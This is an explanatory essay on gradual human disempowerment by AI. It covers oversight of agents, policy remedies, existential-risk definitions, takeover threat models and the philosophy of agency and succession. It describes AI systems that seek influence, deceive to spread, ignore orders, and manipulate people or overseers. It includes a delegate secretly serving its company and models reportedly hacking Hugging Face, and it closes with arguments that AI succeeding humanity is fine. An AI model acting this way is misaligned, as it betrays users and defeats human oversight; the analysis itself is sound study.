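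Firms in the same country have an option that states lack, because one law can bind all of them. A Lancashire mill owner who cut working hours alone risked losing business to his neighbours. John Fielden, who owned cotton mills there, campaigned in Parliament for shorter hours, and the Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited the working day of women and young people in every British textile mill. The head of Hammer Co. could likewise keep employing her buyers if the law required her rival to keep employing its own, at least until someone imported cheaper hammers.

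### What people reacted to in 2025 and 2026

Jedlička points to early signs of resistance, such as hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI models by poisoning their training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. A reaction bears on gradual disempowerment only if it concerns the replacement of people as well as the danger of AI misbehaving, which is true of some recent examples but not others.

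| Reaction | Main concern |
|---|---|
| American dockworkers win a contract that bars fully automated terminals (February 2025) | Replacement of people |
| Illinois bans AI systems from providing therapy (August 2025) | Both |
| Protesters go on hunger strike outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Dangerous AI |
| California passes a law on catastrophic risks from AI (September 2025) | Dangerous AI |
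| California's governor vetoes limits on firing by software (October 2025) | Replacement of human judgement |
| Over 1,000 Amazon employees sign a letter about the company's use of AI (November 2025) | Both |
| OpenAI pauses some training after its models hack Hugging Face (2026) | Dangerous AI |

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a law that makes large developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, including the loss of control over a model. About two weeks later, he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, objecting that it would burden businesses using even innocuous tools. The vetoed bill might have slowed the events at Hammer Co., none of which the signed law would have prevented.

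The dockworkers show that people can resist replacement successfully. They closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. They won because employers could not unload the ships without them, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this kind of leverage. A month after Amazon announced about 14,000 job cuts, its employees wrote a letter asking for a say in how the company used AI, but Amazon had no obligation to act on it.

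Some people have noticed the danger of gradual disempowerment. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. It mentioned economic obsolescence and disempowerment as well as extinction, and tens of thousands of people signed it.

These cases are a small selection, but they fit the prediction drawn from Sahoo's argument fairly well. A company can stop a training run within days of a frightening incident, but replacing people rarely produces an incident. Where people did oppose being replaced, they mostly fought for jobs and pay. Fighting for jobs could still protect human influence, since a dockworker who keeps his job also keeps his power to strike.

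### Human approval of agents' actions

The most common safeguard is to have a person approve what an AI agent does. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people be able to monitor and override AI systems in high-risk uses. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities a supervisor needs.

An AI agent can produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. It also often asks for permission, and because it is usually right, people start to approve its requests without looking closely. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do exactly what its plan describes. After months of this, they know less about the work and are badly prepared for the rare case when the agent makes a serious mistake. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge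 described the same problem in automated factories and aircraft.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, they may train agents to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it. They infer this risk from how developers train models and do not claim to have observed the whole cycle.

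The main proposed remedy is strategic friction, or deliberate obstacles at moments that deserve thought. Suppose an agent asks a purchasing manager for approval 200 times a day, and she spends 20 seconds on each request. That takes her about 67 minutes a day, and she learns very little. If only ten of the requests matter, she could let the agent handle the rest within fixed limits and give each of the ten six minutes. The software might make her write down her own decision on those ten before showing her the agent's, or ask her what evidence would change her mind.

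Employers have to help as well. Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without AI. Employers can also plant errors and give supervisors who miss them a rest or more training. The person who approves an action should not be someone who gains from approving it, such as a manager with a sales target.

People may dislike obstacles meant to stop them from relying on AI too much. Early evidence suggests that users prefer systems without them, even when the obstacles work. Measuring how carefully someone reviews AI output is also a form of surveillance, and an employer could use the results to decide whom to dismiss. A competing company that skips the reviews saves an hour per manager per day.

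Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents just because they adapted to search engines, since a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent acts, often in many steps. Better explanations alone won't solve the problem either, because they take time and attention to read and can be wrong. These arguments are reasonable, but the claim that overseeing AI erodes people's abilities is stronger than its evidence. Some of that evidence is programmers' own reports, and the experienced Norwegian doctors kept their skill after months of working with AI.

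### Measurement and rehearsal

People can't respond to a loss they don't know about. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They also want to track connections between societal systems, such as the use of AI in lobbying, because a loop like the one above would not show up in economic figures alone.

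Companies hold most of this information and have little reason to publish it. Nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies either, so if AI made 40% of a country's major business decisions, officials could not tell whether they had twenty years left to act or had already waited too long. Margaret Mitchell told CBS News that measurement is not enough without action.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations also assess whether they could put people back in charge, which would require keeping the necessary experts and knowledge. A hospital might run its wards without its AI scheduler for one day a month. This would show whether the nurses could still do the scheduling, but not whether the hospital could manage without the software for a year. Hammer Co. might pass a similar test and still be unable to give up its software because it has to compete with its rival's prices.

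### Guaranteed places for people

A law can require people to take part in a decision even when machines could make it alone, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend for fields such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. Such rules can last a long time despite pressure to cut costs. Large airliners still have two pilots, although some manufacturers and airlines want to leave one alone at the controls for part of a long flight. In 2025 Europe's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody had shown this to be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

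The argument for requiring two pilots is based on safety, and would fail if an aircraft became safer with nobody at the controls. Most rules that require a human have the same weakness. To remain justified as AI improves, a rule needs another basis, for example that citizens should answer to fellow citizens in court. The rule also has to give the person enough time and authority to disagree, or it will only ensure that a human signs off on the decision.

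### Limits and taxes on AI activity

Governments could forbid AI systems from owning property, or tax the income they produce and use the money to support human work. Suppose an employee costs a firm £50,000 a year and an AI that does the same job costs £10,000. A tax of £40,000, or 400% of the AI's price, would make the two equally expensive. If the AI's price then fell to £1,000, the tax would have to be 4,900%. As AI improved, firms would gain more from moving the work abroad or describing their AI as ordinary software.

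Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. If only some countries adopt them, the strongest economies may end up as those where people have the least influence. A tax on AI also gives the government a stake in AI's success, as in step 3 of the loop. A lower tax might still give workers time to retrain and countries time to negotiate, even if it did not save every job.

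### Better democratic procedures

Kulveit and colleagues also call for faster, more representative democracy. One method is the citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot study a question and recommend an answer. An Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chairwoman considered the country's ban on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and two-thirds of voters backed repeal in a 2018 referendum. Because assemblies give people time to think, they are too slow for decisions that AI systems revise every week, but they are better suited to setting the rules for those systems.

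Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve people better in the long run, because it would make the state more vulnerable to harmful cultural changes. If most voters had an AI explain each question to them, a small bias in its explanations could swing a referendum.

Sahoo would deliberately accept inefficiency. He wants constitutionally protected budgets for long-term planning, requirements that people deliberate on certain decisions themselves, and barriers between politics and business, such as limits on companies' political speech. With a protected budget, the river authority could keep its hydrologist through every wet winter. But a budget that only a large majority can change could also protect a programme that no longer made sense, which is close to the lock-in of old values that Sahoo fears. American courts would probably strike down many limits on companies' political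 speech, and companies that profited from AI would lobby to stop the barriers from being adopted.

### AI delegates

If AI systems bargain too fast and too well for people to keep up, people could have AI delegates bargain for them. Kulveit and colleagues hope these delegates could represent people faithfully and still compete. Unlike a tax or a delay, a good delegate would not have to slow anything down.

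A person who can't check her AI delegate has to depend on it, because without one she would lose to people who have one. Suppose a tenant would pay up to £1,200 a month for a flat and the landlord would accept £1,000. If she bargains alone against the landlord's AI, she pays £1,180. With a loyal delegate, she would pay £1,100. But the company that runs her delegate also earns fees from landlords, and the delegate settles for £1,150.

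She has lost £50 a month and cannot tell, because she sees only the final rent. Even if she suspected something, she would keep the delegate, since she would pay £30 more without it. The company could take up to £80 a month from her before she would do better alone. If the landlord's AI improved until she would pay £1,195 by herself, that limit would rise to £95. People will put up with a worse delegate as it becomes harder to manage without one.

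The tenant could compare delegates from several companies, as people do with insurance. This works if the companies really compete and their delegates don't all run on the same model. The law could also require delegates to serve only their users, as it requires of lawyers, and inspectors could test them with invented tenants for whom they already knew the best possible rent. A tenants' association could employ experts to check one delegate on behalf of thousands of members. The tenant would still have to trust the association, but she could question its board at meetings and vote it out.

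Richer people may still buy better AI delegates, and even a perfect delegate can only bargain with what its owner has to offer. If a data-centre company offered a landlord the equivalent of £1,300 a month for the land under each flat, and no rent would then suit both him and his tenant, her delegate could not help. Delegates can help people avoid using their money, votes or useful work badly, but can't provide these to people who lack them.

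### Aligning whole systems

The most ambitious remedy is to design economies, states and cultures that keep serving people even when people are no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues call the research this requires "ecosystem alignment". It would study how large numbers of people, AI systems and institutions behave together, because aligning each AI system with its owner is not enough.

Researchers could start with small cases, such as a simulated labour market in which everyone has an AI agent. They could compare rules that might prevent the flood of applications described earlier, including a small fee for each one. A fee might help employers but exclude applicants who couldn't afford it, so the researchers would also have to decide what counted as a good result. People disagree far more deeply about what counts as a good result for a whole society, and whoever could settle that question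 would have a great deal of power over everyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues admit they have no convincing picture of a society in which highly capable AI is everywhere and people still have real influence. They think intervention is still possible, but write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

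## Disempowerment as an existential catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues put a permanent loss of human influence over civilisation in the same class as human extinction, although people who had lost all influence might still be healthy, safe and rich. Whether they are right depends on what makes a catastrophe existential and on what else people would lose along with their influence.

### Catastrophes with survivors

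The usual definition of an existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, because it threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By this standard, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be endurable for humanity as a whole, though not for many of its victims.

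Bostrom divided existential disasters into four kinds:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** human life continues, but humanity never becomes "posthuman", his word for a civilisation with abilities far beyond ours.
- **Shrieks:** a posthuman civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then slowly and irrevocably loses almost everything people value.

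Bostrom's main example of a whimper is evolution. If future beings compete to settle space, those that use all their resources to expand will spread fastest, and little may remain of whatever made their lives worth living. He thought this process could take a very long time but might be impossible to stop once it began, so choices made much earlier could decide the outcome.

Gradual disempowerment is as slow as what Bostrom calls a "whimper", but it doesn't quite fit his definition of one, because people could lose control long before any posthuman civilisation existed. It would be what he calls a "crunch" if AI systems kept people comfortable but blocked any further development. His definition of existential risk covers all intelligent life from Earth, which could include machines, so a thriving civilisation of AI systems might not count as an existential catastrophe.

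In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential. He distinguishes three kinds: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but remains stuck in a terrible form.

He also classifies dystopias by who wants them, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. An enforced dystopia, such as the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, suits its rulers. In an undesired dystopia, nobody likes the system but nobody can leave it. For example, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate this, but each obeys out of fear of the others. In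 a desired dystopia, most inhabitants are content with a world that lacks most of what would make it valuable.

Competition could lead to an undesired dystopia if every firm and state would like to take decisions back from AI but none can do so alone without losing out to rivals. A few generations later, the dystopia might be a desired one, because people who had grown up comfortable and without a say might see no reason to want one.

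Extinction isn't a good definition of existential catastrophe, even for someone who cares only about humans. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects it partly because humanity will inevitably die out. Bostrom likewise doesn't count it as a disaster if civilisation ends after using up the resources within its reach, since humanity would by then have realised much of its potential. Greaves and Bostrom both define the concept by comparing what happens with what could have happened.

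### How the main accounts differ

The best-known early account of a slow AI catastrophe is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It describes one slow failure and one fast one. The slow failure begins because AI is better at reaching goals that people can measure than goals they can't. A program can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. Police can reduce reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging complaints, and a powerful system rewarded for lower figures will find ways to discourage complaints. Investors may own increasingly profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world.

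People would correct such faults for a while by choosing better measures. Eventually this task would become too complicated for them, and they would leave it to AI as well. Christiano doubts that everyone would ever agree things had gone wrong, because looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals that the system would pursue.

In the fast failure, AI training produces systems that seek influence. Such systems would perform well in training because doing so gains them influence. They would then make themselves useful until people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed at once. This failure might come during a war or a natural disaster, or it might come quietly, when generals give an order and find that the machines ignore it.

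The production web, a scenario in Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 classification of large-scale AI risks, does not depend on such ambition. Companies automate to work faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies that can keep up. Once these companies supply one another with everything they need, they have no reason to look after people as workers or customers. In the story, they go on to use up farmland, drinking water and other things people need to survive.

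In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks makes an argument close to Butler's, but about machines that can act on their own. He expects companies and armies to keep copying whichever AI systems help them compete, and this to favour selfish systems, which promote their own spread at the expense of others. Deceiving people and gathering resources could both help a system spread.

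Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the slow build-up of harms described earlier an "accumulative" risk, one that leaves society unable to withstand a shock it would once have survived. A "decisive" risk, by contrast, is a single event, such as an AI takeover, that destroys humanity's prospects. Jedlička also counts Joshua Krook among the writers on gradual loss. Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) is mainly about deskilling. He fears people will lose the ability to think critically, make decisions and even care for one another once it no longer makes sense to rely on humans for these things.

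| Account | What drives the process | Does AI seek power? | How it ends | What makes it permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, slow failure | Pursuit of easily measured goals | Not necessarily | People can't steer society | Human reasoning can't compete with AI manipulation |
| Christiano, fast failure | Training that favours influence-seekers | Yes | Mass failure of automated systems, or a quiet refusal of orders | People can't remove the systems |
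| Critch and Russell | Competition between companies | Not necessarily | Automated companies harm people, perhaps fatally | The companies no longer need people |
| Hendrycks | Selection among AI systems | Increasingly | Possibly extinction | AI systems outcompete people |
| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms | Not necessarily | A shock causes collapse | Society is too weak to recover |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Replacement of people throughout society | No | Disempowerment, possibly extinction | People lose every means of correction together |

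The accounts disagree about whether better technical alignment would be enough. Christiano attributes both of the failures he describes to people not managing to build AI that tries to do what they want, so building such AI should prevent both. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people could lose control even if every system did what its user asked.

The two accounts also differ on what the danger would look like as it approached. In Kasirzadeh's account, a society close to disaster should show visible damage, such as distrust and economic instability, whereas in Christiano's slow failure the official figures could be excellent.

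### From lost influence to catastrophe

A loss of influence amounts to an existential catastrophe if three premises hold:

1. The loss is global.
2. It is permanent.
3. It forfeits most of what humanity could achieve, or leads to extinction.

The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* says that a collapse of civilisation must be global to qualify. The same should apply to disempowerment, so it would not qualify if people lost their influence in some countries but kept it in others. However, Christiano expects states that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. If countries with 30% of the world economy kept people in charge and grew by 3% a year while the rest grew by 10%, their share would be below 2% after fifty years.

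These countries could survive with a small share of the economy, however. They would still have engineers, judges and teachers who knew how to run a society, and some might have nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They could later help the rest of the world regain human control. The loss would be global only if the AI-run states could also decide what happened to the holdouts, for example by conquering them or making their climate unlivable.

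If people everywhere lost their influence and regained it after a century, the disaster would be endurable by Bostrom's definition, even though four generations might have lived without any say in how their world is run. But it would be existential if AI systems used that century to do something irreversible, such as claiming the rest of the solar system and defending it too well for anyone to take it back.

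People living through the loss could not tell whether it was permanent just by waiting. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a loss is permanent only when no realistic way to reverse it remains, and that failure to recover by a given date doesn't prove this. Even in the sixtieth year, someone who called the loss permanent would have to explain why it could not realistically be reversed. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how much influence people have now from their chances of regaining what they lost. Norwegians under German occupation in 1942 had very little influence over their country but a fair chance of getting it back.

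Disempowerment might become irreversible for several reasons. One is dependence, which kept the head of Hammer Co. from switching off her software. If food, medicine and electricity all depended on AI, a general shutdown could kill millions. People might also have lost the skills to build a replacement, and automated police could stop them from trying.

Another reason is that AI systems don't have to die. Human tyrannies often weaken when the tyrant dies, as in Spain, which held free elections less than two years after Franco's death in 1975. An AI system can be copied and repaired, so people could not count on a succession crisis.

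But permanence is the weakest of the three premises, because no one has yet shown why every chance to regain control would fail. Over thousands of years, AI systems might fight one another, break down in a solar storm or change their own policies. Any of these could give people such a chance, provided they survived and still knew how to grow food without machines. Still, a loss of control that lasted ten thousand years would be almost as bad as a permanent one.

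Finally, suppose humanity is prosperous but permanently without a say. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if life became no worse than it is now, people would have lost an enormous amount, because they could no longer direct resources towards ends of their choosing. The size of the loss depends on what one values. Suppose people keep 8% of all resources for ever and AI systems use the rest for things that matter to nobody. If the value of a civilisation grows in proportion to the resources it uses well, humanity has lost 92% of its potential. The loss is much smaller if it is enough for ten billion people to live excellent lives, since 8% of a vast economy could easily support that.

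Some moral theories set the standard even higher. According to the EA Forum, a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call it a dystopia if everyone lived forever like the most privileged people in today's rich countries, because far more happiness would have been possible. By that standard, people could cause an existential catastrophe by settling for too little, even while fully in control.

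AI systems might also use the other 92% well. 80,000 Hours accepts that some kinds of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management, and that humanity might one day choose to hand the future to AI systems it considered worthy. It worries that people could instead hand over control without meaning to, in a way few would endorse, and to AI systems that might not even be conscious.

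The third premise therefore needs either a reason to expect AI systems to use the resources badly or the view that self-government is a large part of what people stand to lose. Drift could be such a reason, because if nobody can correct the systems' goals, small errors can grow, and only luck would keep the results good forever.

The extinction version of the premise avoids most of this disagreement about values, because hardly anyone thinks it would be good for everyone to starve. Kulveit and colleagues reason that people need a substantial part of the world's resources to live well, and that without influence they might not keep it. But the extinction version requires more factual assumptions, namely that the conditions for absolute disempowerment set out earlier are met and that AI systems are unwilling to leave people enough to live on.

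### A separate threat, or a stage on the way to takeover

Gradual disempowerment could be the whole catastrophe or only its first phase. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments on Christiano's essay that it misled readers into imagining a future without robot armies seizing control. Christiano partly agreed. He expected a takeover to follow the slow failure, perhaps within about a year, because AI would be advancing so fast by then. He had focused on the slow failure because people could still have changed the outcome during that period.

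In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes the most likely setting for a takeover as a world in which very few people understand the most important fields. Society would already have stopped following what its machines did, so an AI system would not have to outwit capable and watchful people.

One commenter on the 2019 essay argued that a partial loss would not last. People would either use fairly well-aligned AI to build better AI and undo the damage or, if they had lost the power to do that, go on to lose nearly everything. The commenter allowed for a patchwork, in which AI systems took over the United States and China while Japan's stayed under human control. The argument for recovery holds only if people who could reverse the loss would want to. Kulveit and colleagues describe people who have good reasons for each step toward disempowerment, and those reasons might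 remain just as good with better AI.

Another commenter doubted that AI systems would need to turn violent. The AI systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police one another to prevent one. One reply was that they might attack anyway if they expected people to take their influence back. But if people could no longer do that, AI systems would have no reason to rebel, and disempowerment could be complete without a takeover.

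The relation between the two dangers matters for estimating the total risk. In the scheme of Sienicki and Sienicki, the probability of an existential outcome is

P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

where a catastrophe means a disaster on the scale of civilisation, and Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent loss if one happens. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 10% and Q is 80%. The first term is then 2%. If there is also a 3% chance that people lose their influence permanently without any such disaster, the total is 5%. Someone who considers only sudden disasters has in effect set the last term to zero. But a slow loss that ends in a violent takeover belongs in the first term, and anyone who also adds it to the second counts it twice.

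### What people have said about the odds

No data exist for calculating these probabilities, so published figures are personal opinions. In 2024, Critch gave one of the highest. Kulveit and colleagues quote him as seeing an "additional 50% chance" that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. His figure covers only extinction, so any chance that people survive without influence would add to it.

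Christiano was more hopeful in 2019, when he thought people would probably solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In *My views on "doom"*, published in April 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. He warned readers not to take the numbers as precise. The second figure includes much besides gradual disempowerment, but it shows that he thought people could ruin their future in many ways without an AI takeover.

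Surveys tend to combine different outcomes, so they don't settle the matter. In late 2023 Katja Grace and others asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. Other researchers got a question that counted such an outcome only if it came from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The second question covered only some of the outcomes included in the first, so its answer should not have been higher, and the wording must have affected the answers. Neither question distinguished gradual disempowerment from sudden disempowerment.

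Others rate the danger lower or decline to give a number. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios are. Its reasons for thinking the problem less pressing include that advanced AI may help people solve it if they avoid the other dangers, and that systems that aren't scheming may be unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether Christiano's slow failure is likely enough to worry about, but calls none of its three objections decisive.

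The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and controlling it to become a growing share of human work. A slow spread would give societies time to adapt, but firms would still face competitive pressure to supervise AI less. Their forecast therefore also depends on firms continuing to pay for human control when rivals manage without it.

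The hope that AI will solve the problem has a similar weakness, because companies and governments that gained from the change would have AI advisers at least as good as the voters' and more money to spend on them.

### The idea in public documents and the news

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, the call for a ban described earlier, lists disempowerment separately from extinction. Its signatories therefore endorsed disempowerment as a concern, but did not necessarily agree that it would be as bad as extinction. They asked for a prohibition only until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it. Requiring public support would give people a say in whether to build superintelligence, but would not guarantee them a say afterwards.

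The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts with the backing of some thirty governments, covers part of the same concern under the heading of human autonomy. It lists autonomy among systemic risks, next to the effects of AI on jobs, and discusses loss of control over AI separately. The evidence on autonomy covers topics such as critical thinking, excessive trust in automated advice and AI companions. These are effects on individuals, which researchers can already study, whereas the existential argument is about what humanity as a whole could still change.

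CBS News reported in 2026 that some researchers see an existential danger in letting skills decay and surrendering critical thinking to AI. Jay Chooi told the broadcaster that gradual disempowerment was as worrying as engineered pandemics. By Bostrom's or Ord's definition, however, a society that had forgotten how to make hammers would be in existential danger only if its people could never relearn such skills and lost most of their future as a result.

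## Whether humans should remain the purpose of their tools

People could stop running their civilisation and remain its beneficiaries, as long as AI systems governed, farmed and built for human benefit. But the systems could also stop serving people, and civilisation would then carry on for the sake of something else, perhaps the AI systems themselves. Someone could accept the first outcome and object to the second, just as a patient can be glad to leave an operation to the surgeon but object to a hospital run for the surgeons' sake.

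Whether it would be bad for people to be powerless but well looked after depends on why agency matters. If civilisation stopped being for people, judging whether that was bad would require knowing which other beings could matter morally and what it is permissible to do to the people already alive.

### Agency for its own sake, or for what it secures

On the instrumental view, agency matters only as a means to other things people value. People mostly know their own needs better than others do, and they can often stop bad treatment by complaining, leaving or voting. If an AI system understood people's needs better than they did and never treated them badly, they would lose nothing by giving up their agency.

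On the intrinsic view, agency is worth having even when it brings no other benefit. Suppose two women have identical careers, marriages and friendships. The first woman chose hers. An adviser arranged the second woman's, knowing exactly what she would have chosen. If agency has intrinsic value, the first woman has something valuable that the second lacks.

The real opponent of the view that agency matters in itself thinks a life is good to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. Saying that only welfare matters is not enough to reject that view, because someone could count making one's own choices as part of welfare, and any loss of agency would then be a loss of welfare by definition. Philosophers have tested the claim that only feeling good matters with imaginary cases in which people stay comfortable but stop acting for themselves.

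### Comfortable lives without agency

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone using it might float in a tank with electrodes in her brain and feel that she was writing a great novel. Nozick expected most readers to refuse to plug in for life, because people want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them.

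A defender of welfare can answer that people dislike giving up the life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. About half preferred to stay, and most did if he told them their real life was in a prison. Familiarity explains part of the reaction. But the other half would have left a pleasant life for a real one they knew almost nothing about, which is hard to explain if only feelings matter.

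Nozick's experience machine deceives its users, which a well-run AI civilisation would not have to do. His "result machine" is a better comparison, because it produces in the real world whatever a person would have produced. It could produce the novel a woman would have written, and readers would love it, but she would not be its author. Nozick found it most disturbing that such machines would live people's lives for them. That intuition is strong for novels and friendships but weak for laundry, which people readily leave to washing machines, so at most it shows that agency has intrinsic value in some activities. People who accept this could still disagree about whether governing a country is one of those activities.

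In Scott Alexander's short story *The Whispering Earring* (2012), people gradually lose their agency to a magic earring. The earring first tells each wearer that she would be better off taking it off. If she keeps it on, it advises her on large decisions, then on breakfast, and finally on individual muscle movements. Its advice is always better than what she would have thought of herself, and no wearer ever regrets following it. Wearers become rich and much loved, but after they die, a sage discovers that the thinking parts of their brains have withered.

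The story appeals to the feeling that a success is worth less to someone who contributed nothing to it. Someone who judges a life by its welfare could reply that the wearers were happy and that a shrivelled brain is merely disgusting. That reply works only if somebody was still there to be happy, which the withered brains put in doubt. The story also assumes part of its conclusion, because the earring is never wrong and it begins by warning the wearer against keeping it on.

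John Danaher, an Irish philosopher, described a similar change across a whole society in *The rise of the robots and the crisis of moral patiency* (2019). A moral agent can act and take responsibility for it, while a moral patient is someone others can treat well or badly. Most adults are both. Danaher feared that if machines did the working, caring and fighting, people would become less able and willing to act as agents, and would mostly receive what machines gave them. His argument draws on respect for people who take responsibility. Someone who thinks welfare is what matters would point out that babies are only moral patients and can be very happy. Parents would still be alarmed if a baby never developed beyond that stage, but perhaps only because adults who can't look after themselves usually fare badly.

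In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher suggests that people could develop skill and character in games and virtual worlds, as chess players do even though computers play better. He does not conclude that people should keep their jobs.

Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world where technology makes nearly all effort unnecessary. A drug replaces exercise, a machine could raise a child at least as well as its parents, and shopping is pointless because AI knows the shopper's taste better than she does. These examples draw on the feeling that a task is futile if pressing a button would do it equally well. Bostrom suggests several things that could still fill a life, including pleasure, absorbing experiences, games with self-imposed goals, and commitments to other people. For example, a man who has promised to sing at his grandmother's funeral can't keep the promise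 by playing a recording, even if it sounds better.

A defender of welfare can easily reply to *Deep Utopia* that technology could also cure the sense of futility. Bostrom's problem is separate from disempowerment, because people could keep full control of their machines and still find that nothing needed doing.

### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to object to powerlessness regardless of how much people do for themselves. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers an enslaved man who works, marries and travels as he likes because his kindly master never interferes. Pettit still calls the man unfree, because the master could stop him at any time without having to answer to him. Pettit calls this power domination and defines freedom as its absence. In later work he adds a simple test of freedom, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without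 fear or flattery.

Someone who cares only about welfare would object to masters because of the risk they pose. That risk is large in practice. If a master has a 1% chance each year of turning cruel, the man has about a 40% chance of suffering it at least once in fifty years. Someone who holds this view therefore has good reason to oppose almost every real master, and nearly as good a reason to distrust an AI ruler whose kindness nobody can verify. This view and Pettit's disagree only if the risk is practically zero. Pettit would still object then, because the man would be free only as long as his master allowed it.

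Pettit's argument applies most clearly if one AI system, or the people who own it, could overrule everyone else. It applies less clearly to Hammer Co., where competition leaves nobody in charge. Pettit distinguishes domination by other agents from obstacles such as bad weather, and a market that no one controls has features of both.

Critics of Pettit also object that any large enough group of neighbours could gang up on someone, so on his account everybody is always dominated. He replies that power stops being domination when the people subject to it share control over it, for example through courts and elections. By that standard, people could let AI run almost everything without being dominated, provided they could contest its decisions and replace it.

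### What Kant's principle implies for machines

The best-known statement that persons are ends is in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which holds that people should treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always also as an end and never merely as a means. Customers use a baker as a means to bread, but not merely as a means, because he agrees to this and gains by it. A casino that designs a slot machine to exploit a gambler's compulsion comes much closer to treating him merely as a means.

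The principle forbids people to build or run machines that use others merely as material. It does not require every machine to serve human beings, so an engineer may build a robot to restore a coral reef for the sake of the fish. It also does not require people to operate their machines themselves.

Kant's principle protects all rational beings, so if an AI system ever had reason and purposes of its own, the principle would protect it too, and building it as a servant could be wrong. Noema's *Only God Can Save Us* describes an appeal to the Pope and world leaders that takes the opposite position, that AI systems must always remain "legal objects, never subjects". There may be good practical reasons for that rule, such as preventing companies from avoiding responsibility by blaming their software, but it doesn't follow from Kant's principle.

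In his *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant came closer to saying that the world must be for people. He wrote that all creation would be a mere wasteland without human beings. He meant that only beings capable of morality could give creation a final purpose, so a moral machine might do so as well. But Kant rules out sacrificing living people to make room for such a machine.

In *AI and the Changing Horizon of Human Meaning* (2026), the political philosopher Debora Tonelli warns of a different danger, that people may start adapting themselves to function like machines. She holds that machines should remain tools and never become the purpose of existence. The change she fears is Winner's reverse adaptation applied to people's idea of themselves. Kant would object to it too, since his principle also covers how people treat themselves.

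### The case for succession

Succession is the replacement of humanity by AI as the main bearer of civilisation. Its defenders mostly regard it as a kind of inheritance. The roboticist Hans Moravec, author of *Mind Children* (1988), called future machines "ourselves in more potent form" and thought that people should eventually bow out, as parents do. The argument has three steps:

1. What matters about humanity is its minds, with their knowledge and aspirations, rather than its bodies.
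2. Machines could inherit these and develop them further.
3. Replacement by such machines would therefore continue what matters about humanity.

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, told Jacobin for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that the light of human understanding and consciousness could "go on without meat humans". He also thinks AI will inevitably succeed humans. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that no authority can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time.

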